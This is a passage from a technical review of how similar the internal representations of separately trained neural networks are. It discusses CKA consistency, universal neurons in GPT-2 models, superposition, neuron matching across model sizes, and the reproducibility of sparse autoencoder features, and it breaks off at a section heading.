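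Training on a very narrow range of images does seem to lower universality. In four networks that shared an architecture and a training objective, universality was 0.056 after training on faces, 0.086 after scenes, and 0.102 and 0.106 after two varied collections of objects. The face collection was more than twice the size of ImageNet-1K, so a lack of images can't explain its low score.

The comparison set is also a problem here, because every model was given pictures of everyday objects. A face network had never learned to tell such objects apart, while most of the models it was compared with had been trained on many of them. The comparison also included only one network per collection. Mahner, Roth and colleagues caution that the collections differ in size and composition as well as variety, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of variety.

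### The training objective

Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, asked what determines which models agree, and whether the same models agree on other images. They compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets, including flowers, satellite images and medical scans. For every two datasets $A$ and $B$, they correlated the CKA scores of all 2,016 pairs of models:

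$$\text{consistency}(A,B)=\operatorname{corr}_{f<g}\big(\mathrm{CKA}_A(f,g),\ \mathrm{CKA}_B(f,g)\big)$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are two models. A high value means the pairs most alike on one dataset are also most alike on the other. It doesn't mean the models are similar. For example, three models with pairwise scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on both datasets would be perfectly consistent.

The average consistency was 0.76, so the ranking of pairs on one dataset is a fairly good guide to their ranking on another. The scores themselves changed more than the rankings did. Aircraft and medical images were the least consistent with the other datasets. The universality rankings were also fairly similar on the original photographs and on a set of objects in cluttered scenes, with a correlation of 0.81.

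The training objective made the largest difference, and architecture and size mattered less. Models trained to match images with text were the most alike. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, were less alike, but their similarities were the most consistent. Similarities among supervised classifiers were the least consistent.

The high similarity of the image–text models could be evidence that broader training makes models more alike, because these models also had some of the largest and most varied training sets. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their collection with different objectives also tended to have different training data. No image–text model had trained on ImageNet, and every model trained on ImageNet-21K was supervised. When they repeated the analysis with six reference models chosen to control for architecture and size,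 self-supervised models were still the most consistent, but the training data still differed.

A smaller comparison in the 162-model study used the same captioned photographs to train nine vision transformers, some on the images alone, some by matching images to text, and some by both methods. Those trained only on matching had the lowest universality, although the difference was not significant. Image–text training therefore doesn't obviously make a model more typical when the data stay the same. However, this experiment measured agreement with the study's whole set of models, not agreement among image–text models.

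Mahner, Roth and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. That is reasonable for the whole collection, but their tests were too small to rule out sizeable effects. Among ten self-supervised networks, for example, contrastive training raised universality by an estimated 1.8 standard deviations, but the effect narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests.

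### Narrow training that gives consistent similarities

One result from Ciernik and colleagues seems to contradict the argument for breadth. They compared two versions of four convolutional architectures, one trained on ImageNet-1K and the other only on scenes. Similarities among the scene networks were more consistent across datasets than those among the ImageNet networks. They suggest that a narrow domain may constrain the solution more tightly, while ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes allow networks to rely on different cues and shortcuts.

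The evidence for this possibility is weak. Four networks form only six pairs, so each correlation is based on six points. Consistency could also be high because two related architectures are always the most alike. The experiment doesn't show that scene networks agree with each other more than ImageNet networks do.

The effect of training on more classes depended on the measure of consistency. Models trained on ImageNet-1K were more consistent than those trained on ImageNet-21K under linear CKA, which reflects the overall layout of representations, but less consistent under a version of CKA that emphasises close neighbours. Ciernik and colleagues think the finer classes of ImageNet-21K force models to represent finer details. If so, a broader set of labels could increase one kind of agreement without increasing another.

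They also found that the link between competence and similarity depends on the test images. On ImageNet, there were many pairs of models that both did well but had dissimilar representations, while there were none on datasets from a single domain, such as flowers or pets. Varied images with rich backgrounds may allow several good strategies, in which case models can do well at a broad task without sharing a common representation.

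### A higher score or a larger shared fraction

The evidence that broader training makes models more alike is strongest for the number of tasks. In Park's networks, adding tasks raised similarity while size, architecture and length of training stayed the same. Models trained on ordinarily varied data are plausibly more alike than models trained on very narrow data, but the comparisons involving ImageNet-21K and web collections show no further gain from more variety.

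None of these experiments measures the fraction of features that models share, and Park's results give a reason not to infer it from the CKA scores. Linear regression could recover longitude and latitude almost perfectly from the single-task networks, except those that failed to learn the crossing task. So networks with very different geometries already shared the two features that define the map. Adding tasks seems to have made these features more prominent. In the network trained on all seven tasks, the map was visible in the strongest principal components without any regression.

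A CKA of 0.85 doesn't require much more than this, since a few strong shared directions are enough, as in the earlier example with ten. If two shared directions each carried 8.7% of the variance and 254 private directions split the rest evenly, the score would be about 0.85.

Some evidence also suggests that networks keep using directions outside the map after broad training. Park trained the seven-task network on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, using two tasks at a time. A linear probe fitted to the original cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much when one of the two tasks was distance. The network seems to have stored the new cities partly outside the shared map. A network trained on them from the beginning placed them as accurately as any other city, so their location doesn't explain the error.

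Extra tasks might still increase the shared fraction by removing private features. Park's networks would be suitable for testing this because their shared features are known. One could regress longitude and latitude out of each representation, then count how many of the remaining directions match between networks. If a larger share matched after training on three tasks than after one, broader training would have increased the shared fraction and not just the similarity score.

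## Single neurons compared across training runs

The simplest way to count what two networks share is to compare their neurons one by one, since every network has a fixed list of them. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared language models that differed only in their random starting weights, and found a close match for 1–5% of neurons. That figure depends heavily on the threshold for a match, and it isn't the share of features the models have in common. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models have more matched neurons, but that these make up a smaller share of the total.

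In 2015, Li, Yosinski and colleagues asked whether separately trained image networks learn the same units. Gurnee and colleagues summarise this work as finding that networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same individual directions. In 2023, Dravid, Gandelsman, Efros and Shocher found neurons with similar responses in a range of vision models and named them Rosetta neurons. The 2025 survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* describes these neurons as recurring across architectures, training methods and tasks.

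### The test for universal neurons

Gurnee and colleagues compared five separately trained copies of GPT2-small with each other, and did the same for GPT2-medium and Pythia-160M. They chose models with the same architecture and training data because these should match better than models that also differ in architecture or training data.

They recorded each neuron's activation on up to 100 million tokens of text. For neuron $i$ in model $a$, they found the highest correlation $\rho$ with any neuron in another model $m$. As a baseline, they replaced the neurons in each layer of $m$ with random mixtures of them, which is roughly a rotation of the layer, and again took the highest correlation, $\bar\rho$. If individual neurons had no special role, the mixtures would match about as well as the real neurons. The excess correlation is the average difference over the four other models:

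$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{a,m}-\max_j\bar\rho_{i,j}^{a,m}\right)$$

A neuron counts as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, a cutoff that Gurnee and colleagues admit is arbitrary. Subtracting the baseline makes the test stricter than it sounds. A neuron with an average best correlation of 0.7 and a baseline of 0.3 would fail, because its excess is only 0.4, although the other models clearly contain something very similar.

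The last column of the table multiplies each percentage by the number of neurons. (Gurnee and colleagues also give a count of 1,253 for GPT2-medium, which would be 1.27%.)

| Model | Layers | Neurons | Universal | Approximate number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT2-small | 12 | 36,864 | 4.16% | 1,530 |
| GPT2-medium | 24 | 98,304 | 1.23% | 1,210 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 36,864 | 1.26% | 460 |

GPT2-medium has fewer universal neurons than GPT2-small, both in number and as a share of all its neurons. This counts against the count claim and the fraction claim only if the difference in size caused it, and other factors can produce a gap as large. GPT2-small and Pythia-160M have the same number of layers and neurons, but their percentages of universal neurons differ more than threefold. Those two models differ in training data, dropout (randomly switching off activations during training), numerical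 precision and how they encode word positions. GPT2-medium had the same training data and dropout rate as GPT2-small, but it is both deeper and wider, and two sizes can't establish a trend. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that universal neurons might become rarer in larger models, but left the question open.

Universal neurons are mostly inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that respond to a single feature. Many respond to one word or word fragment, and 18 of the 26 letters have their own universal neuron. Others respond to a token's position in the text, to grammatical features such as plurals, or to topics such as places in Canada.

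Several universal neurons often respond to the same thing. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. Universal neurons therefore outnumber the distinct features they represent.

Models can also have the same overall arrangement of neurons even when few individual neurons match. In all five copies of GPT2-medium, neurons that make particular words more likely become common after the middle layers, and neurons that make particular words less likely outnumber them near the end. The same pattern appeared in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

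### Universal neurons during training

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) applied nearly the same test to five GPT-2 Small models a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training, using 5 million tokens of text. The table gives the percentage of universal neurons at three thresholds for excess correlation.

| Training steps | Above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
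|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most universal neurons had appeared by the first checkpoint. The threshold matters far more than the stage of training, since lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the final figure by 4.7.

At the usual threshold, the final figure of 5.71% is higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found for the same architecture. The most likely reason is that Nandan and colleagues compared models two at a time, so a neuron had to pass the threshold with only one other model rather than on average across four others.

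More than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at the next checkpoint. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers, while neurons in the middle layers changed more.

Nandan and colleagues also tested what universal neurons contribute by setting their outputs to zero. This changed the model's predictions substantially and made them worse, especially when the neurons were in the first layer. Zeroing all the other neurons reportedly made very little difference. If so, GPT-2 Small barely needs about 94% of these neurons, which is hard to believe. I suspect the control group was smaller than the description implies.

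The effect of removing universal neurons is more plausible, but it doesn't show that being shared is why they matter. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights, so zeroing them disturbs the model more than zeroing the same number of typical neurons. A fairer control would remove non-universal neurons with equally large weights. Nandan and colleagues studied only one size of model, so their results can't show whether shared features increase with scale.

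### Shared features in unmatched neurons

Two models can contain the same features and still have few matching neurons, because of superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has neurons. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, worked out how much this lowers the match. They treated each neuron as a weighted sum of uncorrelated features. The correlation between two neurons then depends only on how far their weights overlap. If one neuron responds to a single feature and the other mixes $n$ features equally, including that one, their correlation is

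$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A neuron that mixes three uncorrelated features equally has a correlation of 0.58 with a neuron that represents only one of them. With four features, the correlation is 0.5. The match can be worse if both neurons are mixtures. Suppose one model pairs its features as (1,2), (3,4), (5,6) and so on, while the other pairs them as (2,3), (4,5), (6,7) and so on. No two neurons correlate above 0.5, although the models have essentially the same features. Once the rotated baseline is subtracted, none of these neurons would count as universal.

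Spreading one feature over many neurons has a similar effect. If each of those neurons also carries other features, none of them follows the shared feature closely enough to match a neuron devoted to it.

Longon and colleagues then trained pairs of toy networks to store up to 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Wider networks shared more features, and with 32 neurons both networks stored nearly all 64. Yet when neurons were compared across the two networks by the features they mixed, almost every neuron's best match had a correlation below 0.5. Replacing the neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder raised the match sharply at 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it at 8, where the networks shared fewer features.

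In these networks, the shared fraction of features approached 100% while the neurons continued to match poorly. This result depends on a fixed set of 64 features, nearly all of which the larger networks could represent. It suggests that two copies of GPT-2 could share most of their features even if only 1–5% of their neurons match, but it doesn't show that they do.

### Evidence that neuron axes are not arbitrary

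If superposition scrambled features completely, one network's neurons would be no more likely to match another's than any other set of directions. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, tested this with a score that, unlike CKA and RSA, changes when one network's activations are rotated.

Their method also deals with networks of different widths. For neurons $x_i$ in one network and $y_j$ in the other, with activations standardised so that $x_i^\top y_j$ is a correlation, the score is

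$$\max_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,x_i^\top y_j$$

Here $P_{ij}\ge 0$ is the weight given to the match between neurons $i$ and $j$. Within each network, every neuron has the same total weight, and these totals sum to 1. For networks of equal width, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching.

The equal weights in soft matching prevent wide networks from looking similar to every other network. Suppose networks X and Y have three neurons each and nothing in common, and Z has six neurons copied from X and Y. If every neuron takes its best match, X and Y both score 1 against Z, although they score 0 against each other. Soft matching scores Z at 0.5 with each. The test for universal neurons also lets every neuron take its best match, which is another reason to be careful with that test when models differ in width.

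Khosla and Williams gradually rotated one image classifier's activations and measured the score against another's. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. If neuron axes were arbitrary, rotation would make no difference on average. The score also fell for networks with different random starts, for two architectures, and for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The likely reason is that the activation function acts on each neuron separately, as in Yamins and Nayebi's theorem on matching kinks.

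Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, found that a network's performance depends on the axes of its representations. They rotated a layer of a trained CIFAR-10 classifier, froze it and retrained the layers after it, then repeated this layer by layer. Even after the retraining, accuracy fell about as much as it did when the frozen layers had random weights.

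So a network can't use just any axes, but different networks can use different ones. Brown and colleagues matched neurons one to one between separately trained networks. Except in the narrowest networks, the average correlation between matched neurons was lower than between two untrained networks. That may be because untrained neurons mostly respond to simple properties such as brightness, which would make them easy to match. When Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one trained network into another and froze them, the neurons in later layers matched much better. Part of the mismatch therefore starts in the early layers.

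Brown and colleagues also varied width, from a standard ResNet20 to one 32 times as wide, and the average correlation between matched neurons hardly changed. Kornblith and colleagues had found that CKA approaches 1 as CIFAR-10 networks get wider. The two studies' architectures weren't identical, but the contrast suggests that wider networks can represent the relationships between inputs more similarly without their individual neurons becoming more alike.

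### Matched neurons in larger models

Dravid and colleagues measured how neuron matching changes with size in much larger models. They compared small models with small ones and large models with large ones, which is necessary for testing the shared fraction. The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The vision comparisons paired image generators with image encoders, up to about 5 billion parameters.

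Two neurons counted as a match if each was the other's most correlated neuron in the opposite model. There was no minimum correlation, so the counts aren't comparable with the 1–5% of Gurnee and colleagues. For models with an average of $N$ neurons, the number of matches followed

$$R=cN^{\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and vision models. Ten times as many neurons therefore gives 3.2 to 5 times as many matches, while the matched share falls to between a third and a half of what it was. The upper end is almost exactly the first invented case from the beginning.

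This is the most direct evidence so far on whether shared features increase with scale. For single neurons, it supports the claim that the number shared increases and contradicts the claim that the fraction shared does.

Chance matches don't explain why the number of matching neurons rises with model size. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number didn't rise steadily with size. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the text positions or image patches of one trained model, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. The trend also held for neurons that matched across three model families. The exponents are less certain than the near-perfect fits suggest, because each curve has only three to six points.

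DINOv3 was an exception, because its matches did not rise steadily as its models grew. Dravid and colleagues suspect the cause is a training rule that keeps its intermediate representations close to their state earlier in training. Another possible cause is that its smaller models learned by imitating the largest one.

Duplicate neurons could explain some of the fall in the matched share. Suppose two models each have ten nearly identical neurons for one feature, and small random differences decide which pairs correlate best. On average, only about five of the ten would be mutual best matches, although all ten have good counterparts. If larger models contain more duplicates, the matched share would fall even if the models agreed just as much. Dravid and colleagues partly addressed this by also accepting pairs in which each neuron was among the other's top few matches. This raised the counts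 but left the exponents in a similar range.

The additional matches in larger models tend to be more specialised. Dravid and colleagues looked at the 20 passages that most strongly activated each matched neuron in Pythia. As the models grew, more of these passages were code or mathematics, relative to how common such text is. Randomly chosen unmatched neurons didn't show this shift. The Pythia models all had the same training data, so greater exposure to code can't explain the shift.

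One matched neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model picked out JavaScript from code in six languages. It scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and completeness, while an unmatched neuron that also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09.

Superposition could explain the power law. Dravid and colleagues assume that features have importance $w_r\propto r^{-\beta}$, where $r$ is a feature's rank and $\beta>1$, and that there are always more features than neurons. Let $s_r$ be the variance a feature contributes to its best neuron divided by the variance from everything else. If two neurons have the same $s_r$ for a shared feature and the rest of their activity is uncorrelated, their correlation is $s_r/(1+s_r)$. The feature must therefore supply half of each neuron's variance for a correlation of 0.5.

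A network has a limited budget for isolating features in this way, which grows in proportion to its number of neurons. The best use of the budget solves

$$\max_{s_r\ge0}\ \sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_r s_r\le\kappa N$$

for some constant $\kappa$. The logarithm means that isolating a feature further brings diminishing returns. The solution is

$$s_r=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1$$

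for features ranked above a cutoff $r_0$, and zero for the rest. Most of the added budget goes into isolating the important features more cleanly, so the cutoff grows only as $N^{1/\beta}$, and so does the number of features isolated well enough to match. The measured exponents correspond to $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.

The theory also predicts that matched neurons become more selective as models grow, while the rest remain mixtures. Dravid and colleagues found this in both language and vision models. For the vision models, they had GPT-5.4 judge whether the images that most activated each neuron shared a single visual feature. In larger models, this was true of a larger proportion of matched neurons and a smaller proportion of the others.

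In this theory, both networks draw on the same features in the same order of importance. The matched share of neurons still falls as the networks grow, because most features remain mixed together in different ways. A falling share therefore doesn't imply that the networks have different features. But Dravid and colleagues assumed the common list of features and did not measure $\beta$ independently, so the fit to the power law doesn't show that real models have such a list.

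## How repeatable sparse autoencoder features are within one model

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate the features that superposition mixes together in single neurons. Two SAEs of a common design share only about 30% to 70% of their features, even when they are trained on the same activations from the same model. A low match between the SAEs of two different models may therefore reflect the method's inconsistency rather than a difference between the models.

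### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature activations $z$, and a decoder, which rebuilds $x$ from that list. In the TopK design,

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}_k\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b_{\mathrm{dec}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the average squared error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$. The older ReLU design keeps every positive entry and adds an L1 penalty to the training loss, proportional to the sum of the feature activations.

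The researcher chooses both $k$ and the number of features in the dictionary. Neither design checks whether the model uses the features. Training rewards only sparse and accurate reconstruction. Many different dictionaries can achieve this about equally well, so the random starting weights can affect which one training produces.

### Features shared between two runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, each time choosing the matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it matched the same feature both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

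By this test, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for one layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Some unmatched features were easy to interpret. For example, one of two dictionaries had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other had nothing similar.

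The shared fraction fell as the dictionary grew and as $k$ increased, and it rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. This describes larger dictionaries reasonably well, but the difference between Pythia and Llama is weak evidence about larger models, because the Llama dictionary was also four times as big.

The features that fired most often tended to recur in all the other runs, while the rarest tended to recur in none. But many unshared features fired more often than typical shared ones.

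### Unstable features and the subspaces they span

With only two runs, one can't tell whether an unmatched feature is a one-off or was just unlucky. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature $i$ in one run, with decoder direction $e_i$, they calculated the proportion of the other 95 runs that contained a similar direction:

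$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{r=1}^{95}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j\cos\big(e_i,\,e_j^{(r)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}$$

The average was about 0.75. Roughly half of the features recurred in at least 95% of the runs, while 8–10% recurred in at most 5%. The share of these unstable features fell at first with longer training, but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often responded to fragments of words. Masking unstable features also degraded the SAE's reconstructions and the model's predictions less than masking stable ones did, even though Gerasimov and colleagues masked four times as many unstable features to compensate for how rarely they fire.

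A control experiment used SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, even though their automatically generated descriptions could still score well. Repeatability therefore depends on something the model has learned, and an interpretable feature isn't necessarily repeatable.

A feature can also fail to recur even though both dictionaries cover the same information. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this with artificial 32-dimensional activations built from 80 independent features and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but any particular one of the 20 in only about a quarter of runs. The runs all recovered the plane but represented it with different directions.

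Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also accounted for most of the variation among another run's unstable features. However, these subspaces have an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, and two subspaces that large would overlap a lot by chance. A classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable features by their direction did almost as well on another run, which is stronger evidence. Two models could likewise share a region of activation space even if few of their dictionary entries match.

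One might expect features with many close neighbours to be the least stable, since each run could divide up a crowded region differently. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found the opposite. They measured crowding as a feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In Pythia-70M, a randomly chosen stable feature was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time. The same comparison for firing frequency gave only 61%, where 50% would be chance. (They left out features that almost never fired, which probably weakens the effect of frequency.)

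Lim and colleagues tested whether matched features fired on the same tokens, because crowded features might seem stable only because there is always something nearby to match. The median correlation was 0.90 overall and 0.95 among the most crowded tenth, but no more than 0.03 for the second-best match. The matches therefore appear genuine, and the artificial plane is probably a poor model of most crowded regions.

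The choice of $k$ had a much larger effect than any of this. In Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions, 64% of features recurred in both other runs at $k=64$ and 56% at $k=128$, but only 3.4% did at $k=256$. Most features at $k=256$ never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

### Massive activations and the most important features

Language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. They help create attention sinks, tokens that draw attention largely regardless of their content. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. In the middle layers, the first principal component carried 70% to 99.9% of the variance. (A CKA score computed on such activations would reflect little else.)

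Delisle and Tan ranked each SAE's features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set a feature to zero. The top 50 features were less repeatable than the dictionary as a whole in seven of the ten models. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

This happens because a TopK SAE can rebuild one dominant direction in many ways. Let $v$ be that direction and $u$ any direction at right angles to it. The two features

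$$d_\pm=\cos\theta\,v\pm\sin\theta\,u$$

add up to a multiple of $v$, because their sideways parts cancel:

$$v=\frac{d_++d_-}{2\cos\theta}$$

Another run can use a different sideways direction $u'$, at right angles to both $v$ and $u$. The cosine between any feature in the first pair and any in the second is $\cos^2\theta$. At $\theta=45^\circ$ this is 0.5, too low to count as a match, although both pairs rebuild $v$ perfectly. Such features also look important, because setting one of a pair to zero leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled. At $45^\circ$, the squared error is then half the signal's squared size.

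TopK limits how many features are active but not how strongly they activate, so it does not favor a single feature along $v$ over the pair above. An L1 penalty does, because the pair's total activation is 1.41 times as large. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK in GPT-2, the sharing rate of the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%.

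They also tried removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the output. In the seven affected models, this raised sharing among the top 50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Sharing across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, because the features that together rebuild the dominant direction make up only about 1% of each dictionary. Massive activations therefore explain why the most important features fail to recur, but they don't explain why a third to a half of all features fail to recur.

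### Sharing rates by model size

The table gives the percentage of features with a match in another run, before and after Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction. They used TopK with $k=64$ throughout and gave every dictionary four times as many features as the layer has dimensions. The figures for the 70-billion-parameter model come from only two runs.

| Model | Dictionary size | All features, before | All features, after | Top 50, before | Top 50, after |
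|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia-70M | 2,048 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 81.0 |
| GPT-2 (124M) | 3,072 | 46.6 | 44.3 | 5.5 | 73.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 3,072 | 49.0 | 46.5 | 13.0 | 83.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,192 | 62.9 | 58.7 | 6.0 | 92.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9,216 | 58.1 | 62.1 | 87.0 | 93.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16,384 | 62.4 | 61.1 | 4.0 | 95.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14,336 | 47.8 | 61.4 | 6.0 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16,384 | 66.2 | 68.0 | 39.5 | 94.5 |
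| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 58.1 | 60.6 | 92.0 | 94.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32,768 | 56 | – | 38 | 84 |

Before the removal, the rank correlation between model size and dictionary-wide sharing is about 0.48, which is not statistically significant with ten models. The pattern is clearer after the removal. The three models below 200 million parameters share 44–47% of their features between runs, and the six from 1.4 to 9 billion share 59–68%. Within each group, sharing does not rise steadily with size.

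The difference between the groups may come from the SAE settings. With $k$ fixed at 64, an SAE can use one active feature for every 8 dimensions in Pythia-70M but only one for every 64 in Llama-3.1-8B, and a larger $k$ makes features less repeatable. The difference also disappeared when Delisle and Tan trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on eight of the models, aiming for about the same number of active features. The sharing rate was then 75% for GPT-2 and 77% for Pythia-160M, within the 71–84% range of the six larger models.

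The choice of layer can affect sharing more than the choice of model. In Pythia-1.4B, dictionary-wide sharing was 30% at layer 3 and 63% at layer 12.

Other studies don't establish a trend either. Paulo and Belrose found less sharing in Llama 3 8B than in Pythia-160M, the reverse of the order in the table, which uses Llama-3.1-8B. But their Llama dictionary was eight times larger than Delisle and Tan's and came from a different part of the network, and they applied a stricter test of sharing. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs, the share of stable features was 64% for Pythia-70M, 67% for Pythia-160M and 56% for Pythia-410M, but the Pythia-410M SAE was trained on half as much data.

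### Features that persist in larger dictionaries

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer an explanation for why small dictionaries might be more repeatable. They assume that a model builds all its representations from a fixed list of "atomic" features, with only a few active at a time. Order these features from the most to the least common, and let $p_i$ be the proportion of inputs on which feature $i$ is active. Under certain conditions, a well-trained dictionary with $m$ entries is guaranteed to recover every feature for which

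$$p_i\ \ge\ C\sum_{j>m}p_j$$

for some constant $C$. The sum covers the features for which the dictionary has no room. A larger dictionary makes the sum smaller, so the guarantee extends to rarer features.

If prevalence falls off as $p_j\propto j^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$, the number of guaranteed features grows at least as fast as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$, where $m$ is the dictionary size. With $\alpha=2$, quadrupling the dictionary size doubles the guaranteed number of features and halves their share of the dictionary's entries. This is a lower bound, and simulations by Peng and colleagues recovered many more features.

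Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. When they matched features by direction, 72.6% of those in the 4,096-feature dictionaries for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in every larger dictionary. More common features were more likely to persist. When they matched features by how similarly they activated, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

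Common features also recurred when the training text changed. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, while principal components fitted to those collections shared at most 15%, and usually about 1%.

These results are consistent with the low sharing rates in large dictionaries. In the first model, the persistent 72.6% is about 2,970 directions, or 2.3% of the largest dictionary. A large dictionary still contains the common features, but it adds many rarer ones, which are less likely to recur.

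A larger dictionary is sometimes more repeatable, however. Gerasimov and colleagues found that quadrupling the dictionary to 65,536 features cut the share of unstable features from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M.

Dictionary size can also change what a feature covers. In one of the embedding models, a 512-feature dictionary had a single feature that fired on nearly all words beginning with "a". A 2,048-feature dictionary had separate features for words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as", and the general feature missed most of those words, but it recovered in much larger dictionaries. The loss disappeared when Peng and colleagues raised $k$, the number of active features, in the smaller dictionaries to match the largest, so they suspect that too small a $k$ caused it. A feature in one dictionary may have no single counterpart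 in another, even though both dictionaries cover the same words.

### A baseline from the same model

The convergent fraction, the share of one model's features with a match in another, depends on choices unrelated to how similar the models are. The researcher sets both the dictionary size, which is the denominator, and the threshold for a match. If two models had exactly the same features, but two SAEs trained on the same model shared only 45% of their entries, a comparison between the models would also give about 45%.

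The obvious correction is to train a second SAE on model A and divide the match between models by the match between A's two dictionaries. To see what this ratio measures, let $r_i$ be the chance that feature $i$ reappears in the second dictionary of A, and let $s_i$ be 1 if model B also has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. If the SAE for B finds shared features as reliably as the second SAE for A does, then

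$$\frac{\text{match between models}}{\text{match within one model}}\approx\frac{\sum_i s_i\,r_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

Dividing the match rate between models by the baseline match rate within one model gives the shared fraction, with each feature weighted by its repeatability. This ratio can overstate the fraction of features shared if common features are both more repeatable and more widely shared. Suppose half of A's features are common, reappear 90% of the time and all exist in B, while the other half are rare, reappear 10% of the time and don't exist in B. The match between models is 45% and the baseline is 50%, so the ratio is 90%, although only half of A's features exist in B. Reporting the ratio separately for common and rare features would show this difference.

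Each model size needs its own baseline, the share of features that recur when a sparse autoencoder is retrained on the same model. If two small models share 80% of their features and two large ones also share 80%, but the baselines are 45% and 60%, the measured matches will be 36% and 48%. Without dividing each match by its baseline, this difference would look like convergence with scale.

The baseline also has to use the same layer, $k$, amount of training and matching rule as the comparison between models. That comparison usually matches features by how similarly they activate, because directions in different models aren't directly comparable. A baseline that used the cosine between directions therefore wouldn't be comparable with it. The order of the training data matters too. Lim and colleagues gave every run the same data in the same order, and they point out that this probably makes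 the dictionaries easier to match.

A more repeatable dictionary would reduce the correction. Gerasimov and colleagues built one by pooling features from many runs, keeping those that recurred most often, and then briefly training the combined dictionary. It reconstructed GPT-2's activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. But this procedure favours common features, and whether the shared fraction rises or falls with scale may depend mostly on rare ones.

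## Matching sparse autoencoder features between models of different sizes

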